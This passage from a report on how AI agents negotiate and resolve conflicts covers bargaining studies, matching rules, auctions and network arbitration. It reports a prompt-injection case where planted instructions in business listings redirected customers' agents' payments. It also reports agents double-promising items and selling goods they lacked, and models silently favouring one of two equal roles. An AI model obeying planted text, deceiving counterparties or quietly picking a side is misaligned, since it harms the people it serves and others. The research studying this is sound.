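The mediator's low combined score may have to do with how little it knew. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared direct negotiation with mediation in 30 simulated markets, using four language models. In each market, two agents could exchange two kinds of goods that they valued differently. In mediation, a third copy of the same model proposed a trade to maximise the total gain, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it. Direct negotiation produced higher total gains than mediation when the mediator knew nothing about the agents' values or knew only which good each preferred. When the mediator knew the exact values, total gains came close to the maximum. The two versions also differed in their instructions and in how the agents communicated, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of information. But the power-grid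 mediator worked from proposals and public messages without seeing the agents' private objectives, and mediation did worse under those conditions.

Longer conversations made up for some of that missing knowledge in a smaller test by Erdogan and colleagues. When GPT-5.1 agents knew only their own values, going from two messages to twelve raised their total gain, measured as a percentage of the maximum, by 30.6 points. When they knew each other's exact values, it rose by only 2.8 points. Giving self-interested negotiators full information can also backfire, because some models used it to demand a larger share of a smaller total. A utility could therefore give the exact objectives to a trusted mediator but withhold them from the negotiating agents.

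Other evidence suggests that structure need not reduce efficiency. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A twice as highly as B, and the other had the opposite preference. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. The agents either talked freely, used a fixed message format, or used the format with software that checked each message before delivery. The study ran 30 trials per condition with each of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout.

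| Model | Condition | Efficiency where agents agreed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free talk | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format with checks | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free talk | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format with checks | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

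With the checks in place, results varied less than in free talk, and efficiency was somewhat higher. The format alone made the smaller model's results more erratic, so a protocol without checks doesn't guarantee consistency. These results probably differ from those of the power-grid experiment because the two used different kinds of structure. Albayaydh and Zhao restricted the form of the messages and let the agents decide the terms, whereas the power-grid formula computes the terms. A utility could try the first kind of structure on its negotiating agents before handing the decision to a formula.

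*From Chats to Markets* (2026) supports measuring efficiency and fairness separately when testing agents. Buyers and sellers negotiated over 160 tasks for each model and usually reached agreement. A Claude model reached an efficient deal in 21.2% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 14.5%, but each reached a deal that was both efficient and fair in only about 8%.

### Whether the agents served their principals

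With the same objective and in the same hour, the reserve agent accepted a discharge of 0.235 MW in the negotiated run but refused any discharge in the formula run. Either decision might count as faithful, because the agent's objective ranks the settings but rules none out. If its mandate set a minimum battery charge, the agent would have a limit to defend and its principal could check the result against it. Under the formula, however, the agent's refusal might have made little difference, because the default takes effect without its consent. All three methods ended with similar settings, with little diesel and a modest discharge.

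The instructions also pushed the agents towards agreement for reasons unrelated to cost or reserves. In the mediated method, the cost agent's prompt included the warning that if the agents had not agreed after ten rounds, "you will not be considered in the future". This threat gives an agent a reason to accept a bad deal, though its principal may well prefer no deal. The second tool also pushed towards agreement, because an agent moved closer to the compromise each time it used the tool with any flexibility. Poudel's team says that the tool guarantees convergence, although the reserve agent could still stall by choosing a factor near zero. Agents without such a tool or threat might fail to agree much more often.

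The results come from one simulated hour with two agents, both running on the same model, which is now fairly old. The experiment therefore does not test what happens when one agent is a stronger negotiator than the other. The agents also had no dispute about facts, such as how full the batteries were, and a weighted average would be a poor way to resolve such a dispute.

For real grids, Reiman and Mukherjee would put the settlement through a safety check before any device receives it, and would let operators adjust the weights or switch the procedure off in an emergency. The processing stage could also detect and isolate a malicious program. These safeguards would protect customers who have no agent in the dispute. Their report also describes a one-round formula that scales the programs' requests to equal length, adds them up and selects the feasible setting furthest in the combined direction.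 In a simulation with three conventional programs, its average success was 95.4%, compared with 89.1% for the best scheme that gave each program priority over particular devices. These are the designers' own figures, and they concede that a program able to guess the others' priorities might gain an unfair advantage.

All of this is easier when one utility owns the platform and the devices. If another company owns the batteries, the utility can send a request, but the owner decides whether to follow it. The owner might agree in return for payment or because a regulator requires it. Reiman and Mukherjee leave open who would broker such an agreement and how anyone would enforce it.

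## Bargaining between agents of unequal strength

The two power-grid agents ran on the same language model, so neither side had the better negotiator. In an open market, each principal picks its own agent, and some can pay for a stronger model. Bargaining theory explains which advantages should affect a price, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that the choice of model affects it too.

### What sets a price in theory

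Suppose the seller of a used folding bike would rather keep it than accept less than $30, and the buyer would rather do without it than pay more than $90. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, so the range from $30 to $90 is the zone of agreement. As with the supplement in the translation dispute, the price only determines how the two split the joint gain, which here is $60.

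The Nash bargaining solution, proposed by John Nash in 1950, is the point in the zone that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. For a price *p*, that product is (*p* − 30)(90 − *p*), which is largest at $60. If another buyer offers $50, the seller's reservation price rises to $50 and the solution moves to $70.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model describes the haggling itself. The parties take turns to propose a price, and each rejection costs time, which shrinks the gain. Let *s* and *b* be the seller's and buyer's discount factors: a dollar one round later is worth *s* dollars now to the seller and *b* dollars now to the buyer. A patient party has a factor close to 1. Let *v* be the share of the gain that the seller keeps when the seller proposes, and *w* the share that the buyer keeps when the buyer proposes. A proposer leaves the other party just what waiting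 would be worth, so 1 − *v* = *bw* and 1 − *w* = *sv*. Together these give

*v* = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *sb*).

| Situation | Price of the bike |
|---|---|
| Nash solution | $60.00 |
| Nash solution, with a rival bid of $50 | $70.00 |
| Alternating offers, seller opens, both factors 0.9 | $61.58 |
| The same, but the buyer is in a hurry (*b* = 0.8) | $72.86 |
| The same, but the seller is in a hurry (*s* = 0.8) | $51.43 |

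The two models treat outside offers differently. In Rubinstein's model, the seller can take the rival bid of $50 only by breaking off the talks. Since the seller should get about $60 by staying, a threat to leave isn't credible and the price doesn't change, though a rival bid of $70 would raise it.

Neither bargaining model includes a term for skill, so fully rational agents with the same limits, patience and alternatives reach the same price whoever built them. If replacing one party's AI model changes the price, the difference comes from the agents rather than the people they serve.

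### How much the stronger model gains

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining between unequal agents with real people and their own belongings. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting them. The company ran the market four times. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, and nobody knew that the models differed. Employees exchanged goods for only one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

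An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. If the seller's limit had been the $30 assumed above, using the weaker model would have cut the seller's gain from $35 to $8.

The average effect was smaller. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference is about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 on average and Opus buyers $18.63. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 difference between buyers of the same item, so it probably also reflects some differences in the goods.

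Telling an agent to bargain hard did not make up for a weaker model. Participants who gave this instruction also set higher asking prices, and once Anthropic allowed for that, it found no significant effect on what they earned or paid. The trial was small, the participants were volunteers, and the company was comparing two of its own models.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found these gaps in a larger simulation, which paired nine models with each other as buyers and sellers of 50 real products (cars, electronics and property). Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price, which GPT-4o had estimated. OpenAI's o3 was the toughest bargainer in both roles, though it closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 combined good margins with frequent deals and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5, the weakest seller. The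 multiple is this high in large part because GPT-3.5's margins were thin. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models got better deals in both roles.

The seller's model affected the discount far more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved it by up to 14.9 points. Project Deal shows no such imbalance. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues told only their sellers the wholesale price, which a capable model can use in bargaining.

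### Overspending and taking the first offer

Weak agents also lose money through mistakes. In the simulation by Zhu's team, some buyers exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price, some sellers accepted less than the wholesale price, and some pairs haggled without ever finishing. Buyers with large budgets gave in sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, although they had instructions to get the lowest possible price. They seem to have treated the budget as a measure of the product's worth rather than a limit on what they could spend. A principal could therefore set the limit near the price they expect to pay and make the agent ask before going higher.

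Project Deal produced milder errors. The agent looking for a bike said in its first message that it had up to $100 to spend, which gave the seller a good idea of its limit. Another agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports a more systematic weakness. In its simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, agents for up to 100 customers search for restaurants or contractors, question the agents of up to 300 businesses and pay for an offer. An order missing even one required item or feature is worth nothing to the customer, who still pays for it. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of Claude Sonnet and several small open models.

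Every model tested for this bias favoured the first proposal to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the model chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Competition between businesses can't help a customer whose agent doesn't compare their offers. In Rubinstein's formula, a buyer that never waits has a discount factor of 0, which makes the seller's share 1, so the bike would sell for the full $90.

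The customers' agents did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents given long lists contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor early offer. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum possible gain.

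The experiments showed that some models resist manipulation better than others, though they did not pit a strong model against a weak one. Some businesses put text in their descriptions that imitated system instructions and told customers' agents to choose them. Agents running GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to these businesses, while those running Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost unaffected.

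### Free negotiation against matching rules

A fixed rule can replace bargaining between agents. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) compared free negotiation with five such rules in markets where participants are matched without prices. Five agents, such as job seekers, each had a ranking of five possible partners, such as companies, and each partner had a ranking of the agents.

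In free negotiation, the agents exchanged messages and applications for up to 30 rounds. In one version, software paired them at random each round, and in another, the job seekers chose whom to approach. In the rule-based setting, each job seeker's agent submitted a single ranking, which could be truthful or not, and software computed the matches. All agents ran on either GPT-5.2 with reasoning off or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each setting had 100 trials. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to lie profitably.

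A rule is strategy-proof if an agent can never do better by misreporting its preferences. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem apply to companies X, Y and Z. Ana and Ben both want X most, and X prefers Ben. Ana's second choice is Y, which is Cem's first choice, and Y prefers Ana to Cem. Under the Boston rule, once used to assign school places in Boston, every acceptance is final. X takes Ben and Y takes Cem in the first round, so Ana ends up at Z. Y would have taken her if she had falsely listed it first, so the Boston rule is not strategy-proof.

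Deferred acceptance removes the reason to lie. Companies hold applicants only provisionally, so when X rejects Ana and she applies to Y, Y releases Cem and holds her instead. Ana gets Y with an honest ranking. The outcome is also stable, meaning that nobody has an unacceptable partner and no two parties prefer each other to the partners they have. The Boston rule would have left Ana and Y with good reason to make a private deal.

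| Rule | How it works | Strategy-proof for those applying? | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Companies hold their best applicant provisionally until nobody has anywhere left to apply | Yes | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | The same, but software removes applications that block others without helping the applicant | No | 87% |
| Boston | Companies accept their best applicant for good in every round | No | Lowest of the five |
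| Random serial dictatorship | Applicants choose in a random order | Yes | 99% to 100% |
| Top trading cycles | Applicants trade the priority they have at different companies | Yes | Mostly 70% to 90% with Gemini |

The 95% and 87% figures are for preferences taken from an earlier experiment with people, who were honest only about 55% and 70% of the time under the same two rules.

Deferred acceptance gave a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every setting. Free negotiation with random pairing never did so in more than 60% of trials. When job seekers chose whom to approach, the rate stayed below 70% in most settings but reached 99% or 100% in three. Random serial dictatorship was efficient in at least 99% of trials, compared with at most 46% for random pairing, but this measure of efficiency counts only the job seekers' preferences.

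Part of this advantage comes from the rule's design. Deferred acceptance computes a stable result from the rankings it receives, so the result can be unstable only if agents misreport their preferences. In the experiment, they seldom did. A strategy-proof rule should also reduce the advantage of a stronger model, because agents gain nothing by misreporting. Under the Boston rule, however, agents that lied often got a better partner at the expense of others.

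In the experiments by Hoshino and colleagues, all the agents in a market ran on the same model, so they did not directly test how weak agents fare against stronger ones. A strategy-proof rule makes honesty the best policy, but a weak model still has to recognise this. Gemini lied more often under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which is not, perhaps because top trading cycles is hard to follow. Simple rules may therefore protect weak agents better than rules that are strategy-proof but hard to follow.

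Even a strategy-proof rule can favour one side. Deferred acceptance gives the applicants their best stable outcome and the companies their worst. Alvin Roth proved that no stable rule is strategy-proof for both sides.

These rules do not set a price either. A platform could post a price of $60 for the folding bike and let each agent accept or refuse, which would leave no reason to bluff. But if the buyer's limit were $55, the posted price would prevent a sale worth $25 to the two parties together. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when one buyer and one seller have private limits and either may walk away, generally no rule can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

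### Deals that agents don't honour

A buyer who negotiates a good price gains little if the seller has promised the item to someone else. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents for 30 days. It then ran copies of each market for another week, each with one of five models controlling the same 20 agents. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned, describe them truthfully and keep personal information private.

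All five models nevertheless tried to promise one item to several buyers, 71 times in total. When the team added sales targets and deadlines, the number rose to 107, although the new instructions did not tell the agents to break the rules. The simulated platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, which is how many people trade through messages. A platform that did reserve items would probably prevent most of these double promises.

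The team also told agents to make money at other traders' expense, for instance by listing things they did not own. An agent that followed these instructions obeyed its principal but broke the rules it owed to everyone else. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals went through on the platform even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than described. The share rose to 33.4% under the hostile instructions. GPT-5.4's share rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%.

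Hostile instructions raised average earnings from $20 to $33 a week per agent, mostly through sales of goods the sellers never had. Wang and colleagues then recalculated earnings, assuming that a buyer who inspects a faulty or missing item notices the problem and refuses to pay. Earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under hostile ones, a difference of only 53 cents. Under the hostile instructions, 14 bad deals still went through, all involving shipped goods, which buyers could not inspect before confirming. The assumption is generous, since real buyers miss defects, but the result suggests that inspection protects a buyer even when the seller's agent is dishonest.

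### Whether consent makes the bargain fair

Both agents accepted $38 for the broken bike. If they stayed within their mandates, the deal left each principal better off than no deal, which is an argument for letting it stand. A sale is not invalid just because one side haggled badly. Agents could also narrow existing gaps in bargaining skill between people, since a shy person with a good agent may bargain as well as a confident person.

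But the same is true of a price of $65, so consent can't show that $38 was fair. Consent is even weaker evidence when a principal doesn't know how well their agent performed. Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 4 means an even deal. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Perhaps a few dollars didn't matter to people selling things they no longer wanted. The same proportional loss would matter on a car or a flat, and someone who doesn't notice a loss has no reason to change agents.

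Anthropic asks whether better agents will reinforce existing inequalities. They could if strong models stay expensive, because people with money would get better deals and have more left to pay for the next agent. The trial can't show whether this happens, because the company assigned the models at random and nobody paid for them. Consent seems sufficient when both principals know what kind of agent represents them and could have had one comparable to the other side's. If either condition isn't met, a platform has reason to regulate how its agents bargain.

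### Free bargaining and its alternatives

Free bargaining has some advantages over a matching rule. The parties can keep their limits private, whereas deferred acceptance requires each applicant to submit a full ranking. Agents can also agree on things that no designer listed in advance. In Project Deal, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a free day with another's dog. And two companies can bargain without first finding an authority that both trust. Such an authority may not be neutral, since under deferred acceptance it can favour one side just by choosing that side to apply.

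However, many of these failures can be fixed while still letting the agents set the price. A platform could hold all offers for an hour and deliver them together in random order, so that a fast reply no longer wins the sale. It could also reserve an item once an offer is accepted and block any payment above the buyer's budget. An operator must enforce these rules, but it needs much less information than one that computes the whole outcome.

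Disclosing the relative strength of the agents' models is easy but could hurt the weaker side. A principal who learns that the other side has a stronger model can switch agents or ask a person to check the deal. But a seller's agent that learns the buyer's model is weaker can raise its price. It would be safer to tell the principals before they delegate and to keep the information from the opposing agent.

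Equal access goes further by having the platform offer both sides the same model, as in Anthropic's all-Opus runs. Each side would still know things the other doesn't, such as the wholesale price the seller paid. Both sides would also depend on one supplier, and sellers that all run the same model might find it easier to keep prices high together. A platform that doesn't offer equal access could still replay a sample of its sales with the models swapped and publish the difference in price.

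## Ranking and arbitration in automated network management

A platform that regulates bargaining still lets the agents set the price. Telecommunications engineers often have a coordinator decide instead, because control programs from different suppliers adjust the same equipment and some of them act within a fraction of a second. 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, has covered coordination between such programs since Release 10 of its specifications, according to Janz and colleagues, whose five kinds of conflict appear at the start of this reference.

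The Internet-Draft by Janz and colleagues also matches each kind of conflict to ways of settling it. It is not a standard, and in August 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes such drafts, still listed only the first version. Two of its four authors work for the equipment maker Huawei. Another, Lauri Lovén of the University of Oulu, co-wrote the economic papers on which the draft bases its account of markets, so the draft does not independently confirm them.

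### Four ways to impose a decision

Suppose an energy agent wants to switch off radio cells at night and a coverage agent wants to keep them on. With a priority rule, the higher-ranked agent decides. With an override, the coordinator disables an action whatever the agent's rank, for example by barring all shutdowns during a festival. With a partition, the coordinator divides the cells, giving the energy agent control of six and the coverage agent control of four. With an ordering rule, one agent finishes before the other reads the new state and acts. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has already specified controls of this kind for network software.

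These methods are fast, and a principal can read the rules in advance. They also leave no room for bargaining, so a stronger model gains little. But a priority rule ignores how much each outcome matters. If coverage ranks first, a cell stays on all night for a single phone that the next cell could serve almost as well. The loss can be small when there are few programs and their responsibilities are clear. In the power-grid simulation by Reiman and Mukherjee, the best priority scheme came within about six percentage points of their formula.

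The rules become harder to write as the number of agents grows. Four agents form 6 pairs that may conflict, and 40 agents form 780. Ranking all 40 in a single list avoids writing a rule for each pair, but the right order changes with the situation. Coverage should come first near a stadium on match day, while saving energy should come first in an empty business park at 3 a.m. Each exception needs its own rule, and these rules can also conflict.

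Operators can also rank coverage above energy without deciding how much electricity it is worth using to prevent a dropped call. Coverage then takes priority whether the energy saving is €2 or €2,000. A ranking also doesn't help if the coordinator doesn't know that two actions conflict.

### Which mechanism suits which conflict

| Conflict | Suitable mechanisms, according to Janz and colleagues |
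|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | Refusal and renegotiation, or a priority rule |
| Soft contradiction between goals | A weighted score, negotiation or argumentation |
| Soft contradiction over a limited resource | Prices, partition, priority queues or constraint optimisation |
| Ordering conflict | Checks before execution, ordering, priority or constraint optimisation |
| Interfering effects | Trial in simulation, joint analysis and decision, or assessment afterwards |
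| Collision with a standing rule | Permissions and prohibitions, argumentation, priority, or restating the rule as a goal |

In constraint optimisation, each agent controls some of the settings, and an algorithm searches for the combination with the lowest total penalty. If a rule is restated as a goal, an agent can negotiate with the goal's owner. For example, a 40-watt cap that an engineer set on a transmitter by hand becomes a request, and its owner can agree to an exception.

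Janz and colleagues recommend argumentation when someone will have to explain and defend the decision. They advise against markets when agents disagree about goals. Prices can divide computing time between two agents, but they can't determine whether a network should favour coverage or low energy use. All of this is expert judgement, since the draft reports no experiment comparing the mechanisms.

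### Four correct loops and one breach

A network slice is a virtual network that runs on shared equipment but has its own performance guarantees. In the draft's main example, an operator raises the capacity of a slice that needs very short, reliable delays, taking part of that capacity from a neighbouring slice, the donor. Four control loops, programs that repeatedly observe the network and adjust it, take part in the change.

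| Loop | What it does | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Slice modification | Manages the increase in capacity | Throughout the change |
| Radio | Reduces the donor's share of radio capacity | Within a fraction of a second |
| Admission | Accepts new sessions up to the higher quota | At once |
| Transport | Recalculates paths and queue weights | After seconds to minutes |

Until the transport loop finishes, the donor has less radio capacity, the new sessions are already arriving, and the queues still follow the old weights. The donor misses its latency target and users at the edge of its coverage get too little data, even though each loop has performed its own task correctly.

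Suppose the donor needs 36 units of radio capacity under the old queue weights and 30 under the new ones, and the radio loop cuts the donor's share from 40 units to 32. The donor is 4 units short until the new weights take effect, and then has 2 to spare. A checker that compares only the network's states before and after the change would miss the temporary shortage.

A priority rule would not have helped, because no two loops tried to give the same setting different values. Ranking the enlarged slice above the donor would only have permitted the breach. An ordering rule that made the radio loop wait for the transport loop would have prevented it, but only if someone had known about the problem beforehand. The slice that needed the capacity would also have had to wait, perhaps for minutes.

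### Limits, a decision and a trial

For such cases, Janz and colleagues propose a default with three parts. The first part limits what any agent may propose, through permissions, prohibitions, priorities and partitions. In the example, each slice has a latency limit and a ceiling on its radio capacity. These limits protect people outside the dispute because they apply whichever agent wins.

The second part is a decision mechanism that suits the conflict, in this case a weighted score that selects one plan for both the capacity change and the new sessions. In the third part, software tests each plan on a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the network, and rejects the dangerous ones. If a plan still causes harm in operation, the system restores the last configuration known to work and alerts a human operator.

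The twin would catch the 4-unit shortage only if it simulated the changeover as well as the final state. It also has to be fast enough for the decisions it checks. A ten-second trial could vet the overall plan but not every move of a loop that acts several times a second. Restoring the old settings ends the breach but does not undo a factory stoppage that the breach caused. Janz and colleagues accept that a twin's accuracy varies and that operators must establish it case by case.

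### Placing the agent inside the domain

The draft's other main proposal concerns where an agent should be placed relative to a management domain, ETSI's term for the unit that holds the authoritative record of a network's state, allocates its resources and enforces its policies. A separate IETF draft describes AI agents for network management and, as Janz and colleagues read it, treats them by default as peers of the domain, so agents and the domain can change the same equipment. They consider this the hardest arrangement to coordinate.

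They recommend placing the agent inside the domain, as one service among its control loops, and report that an ETSI study takes the same position. The domain has information about which resources are scarce that an outside agent often lacks, and it already has procedures for settling conflicts. An agent could also sit above the domain and send requests down to it, but it would need a way to learn why the domain rejected a request.

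Placing an agent inside the domain suits one that works for the domain's owner. It seems less suitable for a customer's agent, because the supplier could then overrule the agent that is supposed to bargain with it. Agents in different domains would still be equals, and for them Janz and colleagues turn to markets and negotiation.

### When prices can replace a superior

Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, examine when prices can coordinate agents if no single company controls all the equipment. Prices work reliably if, for any two machines, the groups of services they support either don't overlap or are nested, as in a tree.

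Suppose machine 1 supports services A and B, and machine 2 supports B and C. Each machine can handle one job, and B needs both machines. Three agents value A at €6, B at €10 and C at €6. A rule that serves the highest bid first gives both machines to B, although A and C together are worth €12.

An agent can also gain by lying under this rule. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, each winner pays the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Suppose the agent for A bids €11 instead of €6, so that the rule now serves A and C. Without A, the others would have received B, worth €10, and now they receive C, worth €6. The agent therefore pays €4 for a service it values at €6 and gains €2.

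When dependencies are tree-like, serving the highest bid first gives the best total, and no agent acting alone can gain by lying. When dependencies overlap, a full search of all combinations would restore both properties, but can take too long to be practical on large networks. In simulations of an eight-node network under high load, the highest-bid-first rule missed the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds with one overlap and in none without overlaps.

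The proposed remedy is an integrator, a company that manages the interdependent part and offers the market a simpler product. In the example, it could reserve the machines for A and C and stop selling B. The market would then work as intended, but B's customer would go unserved even on a day when it would pay €15. The economic theory also doesn't guarantee the best result in practice, since a simpler posted price that followed demand did better than the tuned market in four of six high-load settings.

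### Whether the auction's operator is honest

Prices can replace a planner who knows what everybody wants, but an operator still has to collect the bids and send the bills. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) shows how that operator can cheat. Suppose two agents share a server. Either could use two units of capacity alone, but together they can use only three. The first bids €10 per unit and gets two units, and the second bids €5 per unit and gets one. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, the first agent pays €5, because without it the second would have had one more unit, worth €5 to it.

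The operator now pretends that the second agent bid €6. The allocation stays the same, but the first agent's bill rises to €6. That agent sees only its own bid, allocation and bill, which would all be the same in an honest auction where the second agent had really bid €6.

Lovén and colleagues prove that, when bidders compete for shared capacity, no single-round sealed-bid auction can maximize the operator's revenue, give bidders no reason to lie, and leave the operator no profitable way to cheat undetected, all at once. A fixed price per unit, for example, can keep both sides honest but brings in less revenue.

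The operator can accept public checks, with a fixed list of participants and messages that everyone can read, so that bidders can recompute the result. Or the bidders' payments can go to someone else, so that the operator has no reason to inflate them. Neither remedy stops an integrator that earns a share of the payments from creating scarcity by understating its capacity. On the simulated networks, inflating a rival's bid raised the operator's revenue by at most about 0.02% of the total value created, and inventing bidders raised it by 0.9% to 2.2%. The agents that pay these small amounts have no way to notice them.

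### Why a guarantee for one round is not enough

An agent that buys repeatedly may refuse a good offer to get a lower price later. Suppose an operator sells a daily slot for €8 to an agent that values it at €10. Buying every day earns the agent €2 a day, or €20 over ten days. If it refuses for the first two days, it gives up €2 on each of them. But if the operator responds by cutting the price to €4, the agent earns €6 on each of the remaining eight days, or €48 in total.

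*Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (2024) studies the general problem of learning good prices while keeping agents honest. This gets harder the longer agents will accept losses for later gains, and in some conditions it is impossible even with one buyer. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) adds that people who use learning agents often have an incentive to let them pay one another. For example, an agent could pay a rival to bid less, and a guarantee against individual lying does not cover such payments.

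The trilemma paper's theorem covers a single sealed-bid round, and Lovén and colleagues exclude strategic behaviour across rounds from the guarantees they rely on. Janz and colleagues nevertheless credit the paper with showing that guarantees for one round no longer constrain agents that persist and learn, and that monitoring does not deter cheating. Their warning is sound, but research on learning agents supports it better.

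### A judge that fines other agents

*Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025) describes a broker for network slices, built by a group mainly from the French research institute EURECOM and the company BubbleRAN. Each customer has a language-model agent. An optimiser computes three efficient offers, and the agents discuss them with the help of a mediator agent and settle on one. The broker then applies the chosen offer to the network.

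The broker has three branches. Its legislative agents look up regulations and contract terms, and its executive agents monitor the network and carry out the agreement. In the judicial branch, a set of fixed rules gives each message a trust score, while language-model agents look for malicious behaviour. The branch can issue warnings, fines or credits and record binding verdicts. It polices the negotiation, but the negotiating agents still choose the terms.

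The system's builders report that, on a private 5G test network, negotiation gave slices that carry large amounts of data 37% more throughput than a fixed allocation did. They also report 73% lower latency for slices that need short delays, with 8.3% less radio capacity used across the network. This comparison mainly shows that adjusting to current conditions helps, and it does not isolate the effect of the fines.

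The trust score is meant to filter out both invented facts and deliberate manipulation. If honest mistakes also lead to fines, customers with weaker models may be fined more often, which would add to their disadvantage in bargaining. A fined customer would need to see the evidence and have a way to appeal. The three branches belong to one broker, so their independence depends on whoever runs that broker.

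### Arbiters within one organisation

Companies that run many agents of their own have an easier problem, because they can set the rules for all of them. *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends a separate arbiter agent that acts only when another agent asks for a decision. Sending every interaction through it would slow the whole system. The arbiter settles competition for resources by priority, contradictory decisions by confidence scores, and breaches of constraints by rollback. It passes conflicts it can't resolve to a human.

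Microsoft's training unit *Detect and resolve conflicts using GitHub-native arbitration* teaches teams whose agents write code to settle conflicts through human review and automatic checks, without an arbiter agent. A file assigns each part of the code to a human team, which reviews changes to it, and the automatic checks block changes that don't fit together. A conflict goes to a person if it recurs after two attempts to fix it, if a check fails twice in the same way, or if two agents propose incompatible repairs. The person gets a short report on what conflicted, what the agents tried and which options remain. Microsoft warns that without such rules, whichever change arrives first wins.

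| | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | An agent asks for a decision | An automatic check or an assigned review |
| Who decides | An arbiter agent, then a human | The team responsible for the code |
| Main risk | No agent notices the conflict | Human reviewers become a bottleneck |

The last row is an inference, because neither company reports measurements. In the slice example, no loop would have called AWS's arbiter, because each was working correctly. Microsoft's checks would do better in a similar case if the team tested the combined changes, since two changes can merge without error and still break the program together. Confidence scores are also a doubtful way to choose between decisions, because if the agents report their own confidence, the arbiter favors the one that overstates it.

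### Equal rank and no rule

An arbiter agent needs a rule for every conflict it may meet. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do without such a rule. They gave a model two opposing roles in the same prompt, such as buyer and seller, with equal authority and no indication of which should prevail. The study covered eight role pairs, with 20 tasks each, and five small to mid-sized models. Another language model classified the answers.

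When the researchers asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models answered no in 72% of cases. While doing the tasks, they called the roles incompatible in only 22% of answers, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and gave no sign of a conflict in the remaining 42%.

In 45% of answers the model took one side. It offered a compromise in 30%, answered separately for each role in 23% and refused in 2%. Across all eight pairs, the two sides won about equally often, but the results varied widely between pairs. With a buyer and a seller, 48% of answers took the buyer's side and 14% the seller's. Of the compromises for that pair, 62% also leaned towards the buyer.

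If the publisher and the translation company gave equal-ranking instructions to one shared agent, it might therefore favour the publisher without telling either of them. The company that runs the agent could require it to stop and report such a conflict, which is more reliable than changing the prompt alone. When Lee and colleagues presented the roles separately, the models more often answered for each in turn, but their underlying bias towards one role changed much less. The tests used single English prompts and roles with no evidence to weigh. Larger models may disclose more.

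### Who sets the ranks

In the draft's slice example, the score weights each slice by its revenue and by the penalties the operator risks. If a breach costs the operator €1,000 on the enlarged slice and €50 on the donor slice, a plan with a 10% risk of a breach on the enlarged slice has an expected cost of €100. It therefore ranks below a plan that is certain to cause a breach on the donor slice. Whenever this trade-off arises, the ranking serves the operator at the expense of the donor slice's customers. The fixed latency limit protects them only if the operator can't waive it when doing so is cheaper.

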